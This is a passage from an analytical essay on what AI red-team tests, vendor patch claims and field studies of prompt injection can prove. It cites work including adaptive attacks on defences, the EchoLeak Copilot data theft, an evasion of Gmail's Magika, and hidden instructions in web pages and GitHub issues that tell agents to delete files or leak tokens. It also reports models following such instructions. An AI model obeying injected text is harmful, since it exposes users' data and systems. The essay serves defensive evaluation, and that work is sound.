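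Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful replies should change an observer's belief about how often a model gives them. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to either 1% or 0.5% of test prompts, and the observer thinks the two rates equally likely. If 520 prompts produce no harmful reply, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%. Tests of this size therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

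Kaur also says, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 in the first example. A 1% rate predicts about five harmful replies in 520, so finding one also favours the lower rate. The comparison applies to claims about rates, not to the claim that no attack works.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble what the system will meet in use. These are reasonable assumptions for accidents, because a random sample of customers' emails gives a fair idea of how an assistant will handle the next one. But attackers don't choose their emails at random. If one wording in a million gets past a defence, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Attempts may also fail for the same reason, in which case 50 rewordings of one email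 are closer to one attempt than to 50.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for AI agents. A standard injected instruction never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so the formula gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the success rate of that instruction alone. They then ran a search program that revised its text after each failure, with up to 800 tries per scenario. It found text that worked in 75% of the scenarios.

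### Four statuses for a claim

A record of failed attacks needs a label that doesn't turn missing evidence into reassurance. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives each important claim exactly one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded)** means that adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated versions, conditions and period. For a claim about a rate, testers must set the highest acceptable rate before the test, and the upper bound must not exceed it.
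- **Refuted** means that sound evidence shows a violation of something the claim requires.
- **Unresolved** means that important evidence is missing, too uncertain, or not independent enough.
- **Not applicable** means that someone has written down a reason, open to review, why the claim doesn't apply.

Under R-BED, an unresolved claim does not show that a system is safe. An organisation may not fully deploy a system while a claim connected to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, though it may run a restricted trial if a proven control blocks that harm. Without this rule, a system that nobody has attacked would look as secure as one that experts have attacked for months, because neither has a known successful attack.

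Srivastava illustrates the statuses with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Three of 20 notes containing hidden instructions make the agent request a refund above its limit, which refutes the claim that such notes can't override the refund policy. A second claim is that a check on the company's server blocks these refunds whatever the model does. Testers force 25 excessive requests and none goes through, but the claim remains unresolved because the upper bound on the success rate is 13.7%, above the 10% allowed. After the company adds an independent authorisation control, a reviewer from outside the development team forces 60 requests. None goes through, the upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim becomes supported for that version.

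These bounds come from a two-sided interval, which is stricter than the formula above. With this interval, 29 attempts with no successful attack give an upper bound of 11.9%, and meeting a 10% limit takes 36 such attempts. Testers therefore have to choose both the formula and the limit in advance.

The 60 attempts are fairly persuasive because they test an ordinary program outside the model. Sixty failed emails would be much weaker evidence that the model itself can't be fooled.

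R-BED separately records how independent the testers are:

| Level | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system |
| I1 | A separate team under the same management line |
| I2 | An independent function in the same organisation, with its own management line |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome |

Independence doesn't make evidence correct, as Srivastava notes, because an outside tester can still run a poor test. Nobody has shown that R-BED leads to better decisions. One of its untested hypotheses is that independent testers find failures that a system's own team misses, but the history of defences against attacks on AI gives this considerable support.

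### How defences have fared against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is tested against. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, and their developers had claimed that they would resist an attacker with full access to the model.

The standard attack on such a model uses its gradient, which indicates how each small change to an image would affect the model's answer. The attack repeatedly makes the small change that most increases the model's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The standard attack then failed, although images that would fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the gradient or averaging over the randomness.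 They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, under the threat models specified in the original defence papers.

Nasr and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 defences for language models. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter around the model, and two depend on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

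The attackers had considerable resources. The search program had 800 tries per scenario and could see a filter's confidence score. Another attack used a model that learned from its own results and had the methods section of each defence's paper. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

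The results for some of the defences, with two different models behind them, show what the search added:

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a trained classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
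| Model Armor | Filters with Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A defence that fails this test may still be worth having. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but the search succeeded less often against it on GPT-5 Mini. The program ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs, so part of that drop may be chance. They also accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. They gave the attackers ample resources to find out whether anyone could break the defences, and did not try to measure how few resources an attack would need.

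The 12 defences were not a random sample either. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which suit fewer tasks and have the agent settle its plan before reading outside text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The high success rates are therefore evidence about defences that leave the decision to a model, but not much evidence about those that restrict what outside text can influence.

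A later comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found the same pattern. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on fixed tests, including PIGuard and MELON. That figure comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so it overstates the rate across all 420 cases in the fixed test.

### When a failed attack is informative

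A failed attack is better evidence of security when the attacker was strong. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models and found that attack success depended on the difference in general ability between them. A weak attacker will usually fail against a much more capable model. A team that repeats the same test every year may therefore report steady progress in security merely because the target models have become more capable while its attackers have not.

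Failed attacks seem to have made some models look more resistant to prompt injection than they were. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a large human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built an attacker from many AI agents that share notes as they search. It reliably made models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust, and it did better when the agents were more capable. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, and the team had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model. The result undermines the claim that prompt injection is solved for these models, but it doesn't show that an attacker could steal data from a Gemini product.

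Testers also need to state how many attempts they made, over what period, and with what feedback. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON. A tester who stopped after 50 queries would have missed more than half of the successes against GPT-5 Mini.

Finally, a failed attack is hard to interpret without a positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works. When testing a defence, the simplest control is to run the same attack with the defence switched off. In *The Devil in the Context* (2026), no attack succeeded against any defence on a selection of older test cases, but none succeeded without a defence either, so the zeros were no evidence that the defences worked. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL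 and 20% with MELON. These rates are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases, so a single case could account for the difference between MELON and no defence.

Some controls don't need a second system. For attacks on image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues recommend removing the limit on how much the attack may change the image. Without that limit the attack should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

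Kaur expresses the same idea in numbers. Suppose a test method succeeds against 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that a system is secure by nine. If the method reports success against 90% of both, perhaps because its judge flags nearly everything as a successful attack, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself show that a method can tell secure systems from insecure ones.

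*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a negative result that meets most of these conditions. An AI attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.02%, but that figure isn't reliable because the attempts were not random. The better evidence is that the same attacker broke the other defences but not the filter. The result covers only leaks in replies, and such a filter wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a file.

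### "This attack has been patched"

A vendor that announces a patch is claiming that a vulnerability is gone, and the evidence required depends on what the vendor means by that claim. Srivastava treats every change to a system as a new claim with its own burden of proof, and distinguishes a proposed fix from a verified one.

The narrowest claim that a system is secure is that a published attack no longer works on it. Testers can check this by repeating the attack, but if it originally worked only one time in twenty, they would need 59 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 5%. They should also run the same attack on the unpatched version to check that a mistake in their set-up isn't causing the failures. For a hosted product such as Copilot, only the vendor can normally do that, so its announcement is much more useful if it gives the results for both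 versions.

A vendor may instead mean that variants of the attack no longer work. That claim needs testers who know how the patch works, try to get around it, and state how long they tried. Knowing how the defence works can help an attacker considerably. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

In its broadest sense, a claim that a system is secure means that the underlying weakness is gone. To support that claim for prompt injection, the vendor would need to show that it has changed the design, for example by giving a separate program control over outgoing messages, and then test that program.

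Even for a well-tested patch, a security claim needs a date and a version. Under Srivastava's default rules, a major change to a component that the evidence critically depends on invalidates that evidence, and the claim returns to "unresolved" until someone tests it again. Replacing the model inside a patched assistant could be such a change. For serious harms, the people who verify the patch must also be different from those who wrote it. An announcement that an attack "has been patched", with no test results, would also start as "unresolved".

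## Tests against products in use

Outsiders can rarely check a vendor's patch because they don't control the product. A deployed system surrounds the model with filters and permissions that a tester can't see, and the vendor can change them without notice. When an attack fails, the tester often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it.

Legal restrictions also limit what testers can try. Many countries make it a crime to access a computer system without permission, and a product's terms of service may forbid attacks even from the tester's own account. Researchers therefore tend to attack accounts they own, using data they planted, and to make far fewer attempts than they would in a laboratory. Those attempts are usually enough to show that an attack exists but too few to estimate how often it works.

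A test on the product covers every safeguard at once, including those the tester doesn't know about. An attack that works on the model alone may be harmless in the product, or may need conditions that no laboratory test would have revealed.

### From a file classifier to Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware, but running every scanner on every file would be too slow. Instead, it identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One of the tools it uses to identify files is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public. If Magika misidentifies the file type of a malicious PDF, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it.

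In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tried to cause that mistake. Milad Nasr also led the tests of 12 language-model defences described earlier. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission. Gmail was then running the same weights as the public release, so they could develop the attack on their own copy. They checked that the two matched by sending sample files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the copy's.

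| Target | What the attacker could change | Files tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika alone | Any byte, even if the file stopped working | 1,130 files of 113 types | 90% misidentified after 5 changed bytes |
| Magika alone | Only bytes that leave the file working | Seven common formats | 90% misidentified after 13 changed bytes, 100% with more |
| Gmail | Bytes and file extension | One malicious PDF | Delivered |

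The 90% figure is a rate for the model, and the paper reports only one file delivered through Gmail. The abstract joins these two results, so a reader could easily take 90% as the share of malware that got through Gmail.

The attackers had to do more than fool Magika to get that file through Gmail. Gmail refuses files ending in .exe at upload, and it seemed to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so they removed the extension. They also picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, and altered it to fool older file-identification tools. The message then arrived in a second account they owned. A file without an extension might not open on a recipient's computer, although this one opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux.

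The written account of the Gmail test gives no result for the same PDF, also sent without its extension, before the attackers changed bytes in it to fool Magika. Popular scanners had already missed the file, so Gmail might have delivered it without those changes. The test shows that this malicious PDF could get through Gmail, but it is weaker evidence that the attack on Magika was the reason.

Google's response was unusually thorough. Nasr and colleagues first considered giving Gmail a retrained copy of Magika that outsiders would not have. This cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%, but the rate rose again when the attacker trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The team then designed a version that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker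 had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put it into Gmail, where it adds less than a microsecond per file. The team acknowledges that an attacker who could make very many queries, or who obtained the private model and its key, might still succeed.

Anyone with the old public weights can still test the 13-byte result on the model, but outsiders can't repeat the delivery through Gmail.

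### Traffic signs and cars that remember them

An attacker often has no copy of the model inside a product, such as the traffic-sign recognition software that lets a car read stop signs and speed limits from camera images. Researchers published many attacks in which a sticker or printed pattern hides a sign from this software or makes it detect a sign that isn't there, but generally tested them on academic models.

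Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks against commercial systems in a study for NDSS 2025, a security conference. The team mainly used stickers with swirling, multicoloured designs, according to UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the work as a doctoral student. Overall success rates were much lower than the team had expected from the earlier research.

Wang's team identified a potentially major reason why attacks that succeed in laboratory tests can fail against commercial systems. Many of these systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it, which the team calls spatial memorisation. A laboratory test usually measures the share of individual images the model gets wrong. On the road, a sticker meant to hide a stop sign has to work in every image as the car approaches, because the system stores the sign after a single correct reading.

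A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the car takes 20 images on its approach, each image is independent, and one recognition is enough. A sticker that hides a real sign in 90% of images would look very effective in the laboratory, while one that makes the software see a false sign in only 10% of images would look like a failure. For the car as a whole, the chances are

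> real sign hidden in all 20 images: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%
>
> false sign seen in at least one of 20 images: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Memory therefore makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because successive images of the same sticker look alike, so an attack that fools the software on one image tends to fool it on the others. Wang's team built success measures that account for memory and used them to reassess earlier attacks. Some of their findings contradict claims in the original papers.

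The original rates may have been accurate for single images, but they didn't predict well what a car would do, because the laboratory tests left out the product's memory. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since attacks tuned to one model often fail on another, and the researchers couldn't inspect the commercial models.

The low success rates don't show that the cars are secure either. Most of the attacks came from research that did not consider memory, so they weren't adaptive attacks on these systems. An attacker who knew about the memory could concentrate on false signs, or on hiding a sign for the car's whole approach.

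UC Irvine's announcement is more alarming than the overall results. It quotes Wang as saying that anyone can foil these systems with just a programming language, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. That describes how cheaply someone can make a sticker, not how often the sticker works on a given car.

### What the finders of EchoLeak showed

Aim Security developed an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak, without a copy of the product or help from Microsoft. Adir Gruss, the firm's co-founder, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team took about three months to work out how the product worked.

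*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Security's own account of the vulnerability it found in Copilot. Aim Security demonstrated data theft without a click, as well as ways past a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links, and a restriction on where the page may load images from. The attack email also stopped Copilot from citing it as a source.

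The team didn't know how Copilot selects emails when it answers a question, so it had to experiment to find a form of email that Copilot would pick up. Ravia reports that this form worked for questions on various topics but doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary employee's questions would have set off the attack.

The published accounts differ on whether the victim had to ask Copilot a question. Goldman writes that Copilot scans email in the background and so reads the malicious message without being prompted. In Ravia's more detailed technical account, Copilot retrieves the message in response to a question, as in the threat model of Reddy and Gujral. Ravia's account is more credible, but a complete, timestamped record of one attack would have settled the question.

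Some of the finders' claims go beyond what they demonstrated. Ravia says that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, and concludes that organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk. The inference is reasonable because the team had studied the product for months, but they could not see Microsoft's internal controls. The finders also argue that other assistants share the weakness because these systems mix trusted and untrusted text.

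Other sources support that wider claim. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot itself, in which a malicious email made the assistant collect private data and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The earlier attack required the victim to click on the link, so the claim that EchoLeak was first depends on its needing no click.

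### What Microsoft confirmed, and what happened to customers

Microsoft confirmed less than the finders reported. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. In its severity rating, Microsoft also marked the report as confirmed and an official fix as available. The record doesn't describe the steps of the attack or identify the data it could reach.

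The same rating lists exploit code as "unproven", even though Aim Security had a working attack. The two are consistent because "unproven" also covers flaws with no available exploit code.

There is no known case of a customer losing data to EchoLeak, but the statements to this effect vary in strength:

- Ravia writes that Aim Security is "not aware" of any affected customers, and later on the same page that Microsoft "has confirmed" there were none.
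- Microsoft's spokesperson told Goldman that the report had allowed the company to act before the flaw affected customers.
- Microsoft's advisory, in a copy at exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has "No" in the field for exploitation.
- CISA's assessment of 14 June 2025, in the GCVE record, gives exploitation as "none".

These four findings are not independent, because they depend almost entirely on Microsoft. Aim Security couldn't see other organisations' accounts, and CISA's entry, made three days after publication, probably reflects the absence of public reports. The flaw remained open from at least January to May 2025, and neither Goldman's article nor Ravia's account explains how Microsoft established that nobody had used it in that time.

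Customers would have had trouble checking for themselves whether data had been stolen. Copilot's answer didn't mention the malicious email, and the data left through one of Microsoft's own services. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the same difficulty with ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT Deep Research. In that attack, the data left directly from the provider's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers.

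### Vendor confirmation as evidence

Unlike outsiders, a vendor has the server logs, the old version of the product and the settings of every filter, and it can rerun an attack with one safeguard switched off at a time. It also has a commercial interest in the result, which affects some of its statements much more than others.

A vendor's confirmation that a flaw exists is strong evidence, because the admission may embarrass the vendor. Vendors don't always minimise such flaws. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as more severe than the US National Vulnerability Database did, even though only Microsoft had a product to protect. A denial is weaker evidence, because the vendor benefits from it and may have tried an unreliable attack only a few times.

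A vendor's statement that it has fixed the flaw falls somewhere between these. The vendor knows what it changed but may not know what else an attacker could try. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix for EchoLeak in April 2025, then found further security issues around the flaw in May. If Microsoft had announced the April fix as final, it would have been honestly mistaken.

In its advisory for EchoLeak, Microsoft says that it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability and that users do not need to do anything. The same words appear in its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*, the latter of which concerns another command injection that let outsiders obtain information from Copilot. Each statement may be true, but it applies only to the flaw it describes.

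"No customers were affected" is a convenient statement for a vendor to make and a hard one for anyone else to test. A company could say it after searching every relevant log and finding nothing, or after barely looking. The statement would be much better evidence if the vendor said which logs it searched, what trace the attack would have left, and whether the logs went back to the day the flaw first appeared. An outside auditor could check those details without the vendor publishing any customer data.

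The researchers in the Gmail study could work with the team that ran the product, and their defence went into use. But most of them worked for the same company as that team, so the study would rate I2 at best on Srivastava's scale of independence, the level for an independent function within the same organisation. The affected team also approved publication. Readers can't tell how many similar studies a company has carried out and not published.

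Finders have interests too. Aim Security sold protection for AI assistants, and Gruss told Goldman that he "would be terrified" to be running a company that was adopting AI agents. When a finder and a vendor with opposing interests agree on a fact, as Aim Security and Microsoft did on the existence of EchoLeak, the fact is about as well supported as a reader can expect without third-party confirmation. They also agreed that there were no known victims, but Aim Security had no separate evidence of this.

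### Recording a test that nobody can repeat

If a vendor is about to repair a flaw, the testers' record may soon be the only evidence of how the product behaved. To let others assess the result later, the record needs at least the following:

- The date and time of every attempt, with the time zone, so that the vendor can find the same events in its logs.
- The version, or the best available substitute. A car has a software version that testers can write down. For a hosted assistant, they can record the model name it displays and its answers to a fixed set of harmless questions before and after the test. If those answers change sharply, the vendor may have updated the product in between.
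- The settings, including the type of account, the assistant's permissions, the data within its reach and any protection that the testers switched off or avoided. The Gmail result would be misleading without the fact that the file had no extension.
- Complete transcripts of what went in and what came out, along with any logs from the server that received the data. Screenshots of the successful attempt alone don't show what happened before it. Testers who can't safely publish a working attack can still give the full transcript to a reviewer.
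- The number of attempts, including failures, and the rule for deciding when to stop. One success in one planned attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Twenty successes in twenty independent attempts rule out rates below 86%. If testers kept trying until something worked and reported only that attempt, neither figure applies.
- An independent witness who saw the attack work before the repair, ideally on an account that the finders had not prepared. The same person should run a comparison without the attack, such as an ordinary email or an unaltered file.

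A vendor's confirmation can serve as evidence that a flaw exists, but a claim that a repair works, or that nobody was harmed, should be confirmed by someone who loses nothing if it proves false. Researchers who find a flaw can arrange this while they wait for the vendor, by having a second laboratory observe the test under the same promise of secrecy. Aim Security and Microsoft had about four months between the first report and the final fix, which was ample time for someone else to run the attack 20 times and count how often it succeeded.

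## Evidence that real attackers use an attack

Researchers can show that an attack works on a product without showing that anyone has used it on a victim. Evidence of real use has to come from traces that attackers leave, such as a hidden instruction on a web page, a line in a server log or an unexplained payment. Headlines describe all of these as attacks "in the wild", a phrase that can refer to any of five findings:

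| Finding | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Malicious content exists | The text itself, with enough context to show that its author wanted an AI system to follow it |
| It reached a system | A record that an AI system retrieved the text |
| The system obeyed | A log of what the system did, and a comparison run without the text |
| Harm followed | A loss, leak or wrong decision that those actions caused |
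| The attacker is identified | Account records, payment details or other links between the text and a person or group |

Each of the first four findings depends on the one before it. An AI system may never read the page with the hidden instruction, may read it and ignore it, or may obey it without harming anyone. The attacker's identity is a separate question. A shop that hides an instruction on its own website is easy to identify even if no AI system has visited the site, while a company may lose data and never learn who took it.

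### Google's search of a web archive

In April 2026, threat intelligence researchers at Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on the public web. They searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. A program first looked for common injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers then used Google's language model Gemini to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it belonged in the document around it. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most pages that contain such phrases are research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

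The researchers found many pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners tried to make assistants recommend their business, add useful context to summaries, or stay away from the site. One lured AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few crude prompts tried to steal data. Others told assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025, and took this as a sign that attackers had not yet adopted that research at scale.

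The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts. Chance could easily explain a 32% increase from 25 prompts to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether the figure accounts for that. The 32% alone is therefore weak support for Google's expectation that attacks will soon grow in scale and sophistication, although Google also argues that AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attacks are becoming cheaper.

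Press coverage overstated the study's findings. AI News (2026) reported that web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. The researchers had shown that malicious text exists, but they reported no agent that obeyed it.

### Unit 42 and the advertisement "bypass"

A month before Google's study, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, a report based on the company's monitoring data. The report lists 22 techniques that people had used to build or hide prompt injections on websites. Its main example is a scam page advertising "military glasses", which contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement.

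Unit 42 describes a scam page with hidden text written for an AI ad reviewer, which is good evidence of intent. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has succeeded against a deployed ad checker, although it calls this one the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading. To establish a bypass, the advertising platform would have to confirm that an AI system reviewed the page, approved it, and would have rejected it without the hidden text. The last condition matters because a poor reviewer might have approved the scam anyway.

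Unit 42 rates the severity of each prompt by what its author wanted, because it has "limited defensive visibility" into which techniques succeed. It therefore rates a hidden comment that tells an AI system to delete its database as "critical", whether or not any system that reads the page has a database. It gave the same rating to a personal website whose copyright notice asks AI systems for a company's contact details.

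Google judged a similar instruction to delete files unlikely to succeed, and compared it to the pranks and experiments in its other categories. That judgment is compatible with the "critical" rating, which describes the harm if the prompt works. The rating doesn't account for the chance that the prompt will work, so it isn't a measure of actual danger.

### What both reports found and what neither could see

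Both reports show that people are placing instructions for AI systems on public websites, and that a few of these instructions are meant to cause theft or destruction, while much of the activity is less serious. The most common intent in Unit 42's data was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't give a total, so 14.2% could be a handful of pages or thousands.

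Their conclusions seem to differ more. Unit 42 says that attackers are actively weaponising prompt injection, whereas Google describes experiments of limited sophistication. The samples probably explain part of the difference, since a security company's monitoring is likely to pick up more scam sites than a general web archive. Google's search was also poorly suited to finding sophisticated attacks, because a skilled attacker can avoid the popular phrases it covered. Aim Security wrote its email to get past a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, so a simple phrase search would probably have missed it.

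Neither group reports data from the AI systems that might have read these pages, so both have evidence for the first of the five findings but not for the second, third or fourth. They searched websites, so they would miss an attack like Aim Security's, which arrives in a private inbox. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media.

The security company Forcepoint published a report in the same week as Google's. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same prompt templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

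### How common the content is

Prompt injections that share a template are not necessarily coordinated. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 15,387 prompt injections on websites, 95% of which used one of 54 templates. One template, which tells an AI system to return random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts (roughly, websites). The data show no coordination, and site owners may have copied text they saw elsewhere.

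Unlike Google and Unit 42, Khodayari and colleagues report how many web addresses they searched. They searched 1.2 billion from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched. Site operators had written about four-fifths of the prompts themselves.

Most of the prompts in the full collection, which includes results from two other search services, are attempts by website operators to resist AI systems that read their sites. About 8,900 tried to disrupt those systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 tried to protect personal data or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose AI bots (some prompts had more than one aim). Only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

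Many of the prompts were also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of the affected Common Crawl pages made a year earlier, and 66% of the copies they found already contained a prompt injection. A count from a new snapshot therefore includes many of the same pages again, and a prompt found for the first time isn't necessarily new.

The studies differ widely on how often people hide the text. Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the prompts as invisible to human visitors, but visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Both figures may be accurate for their samples, so neither is a safe estimate for the whole web.

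Prompt injection is far more common where the author has something to gain from a particular reader. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden prompts in 2,030 of 196,682 resumes, or about 1%. In validation, the detector's precision was 86.1%, so about one in seven of the resumes it flagged was a false alarm. If that rate held throughout, about 1,750 of the detections were real, although the study treats its 1% estimate as a lower bound. A resume is also more likely than an ordinary web page to reach its intended reader, and it names the person who stands to benefit. But counting hidden prompts can't show whether they led a screening system to promote anyone.

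### Attacks on coding agents

The most detailed recent evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Many projects there use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write a bug report. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents.

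Language models classified the hidden text, and a program removed text that came from the projects' own templates. People then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items individually. They found that 2,281 addressed AI agents and that 43 of those were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Two-thirds of the 2,281 were messages from projects to their own agents, and the rest restricted what agents could do or steered what they wrote.

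The model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items the model had categorised differently. If Nakibly and Babo had relied on the model, they would have reported almost 24 times as many attacks and missed about a quarter of the real ones.

The trend also depends on whether one counts all hidden text for AI agents or only attacks. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such text in new bug reports and proposed changes more than doubled, mainly because projects were using it to coordinate their own agents. Attacks numbered 15, 5, 8 and 4 in those four months, and one account posted 11 of June's 15 on a single day. The doubling is therefore not evidence of more prompt injection attacks.

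The attacks were rare, but many were carefully targeted. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular type of agent that the project ran. Nine used names of tools or output fields found only in the project's workflow files, so their authors must have studied those files. One bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, hid an order for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Such tailoring is much stronger evidence of intent than a stock phrase on a personal website.

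### Whether the systems would have obeyed

Field studies rarely show what an AI system did with the text, but researchers can give the same text to a model in a laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different prompts from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise those pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials when given the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when given its HTML. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text trials.

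The rate was only 0.2% when models received the full server response, but about a quarter of those trials ended in errors because the input was too long, so the low rate may not mean the models resisted the attack. In six trials, models pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 GitHub attacks on five models, each acting as the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted. The agents had fake tools that recorded commands without running them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, carried out eight of the attacks, one of them only partly. The other four models carried out none. No attack worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

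An attack counted as successful only if the model took the action with the hidden text but not without it. The ad review case lacked this comparison. But each model faced each attack only once, and its instructions only approximated those of the real agents, so the attacks could succeed more or less often in practice.

Nakibly and Babo do describe one agent in real use that followed hidden text. A project called Fleet hid a request in its template for any agent filling it in to name its tool and model. In the proposed change they examined, the agent did so. This is a single harmless case, and the project itself wrote the request, but it shows that text hidden from people can influence a working agent.

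### Criminals, researchers and pranksters

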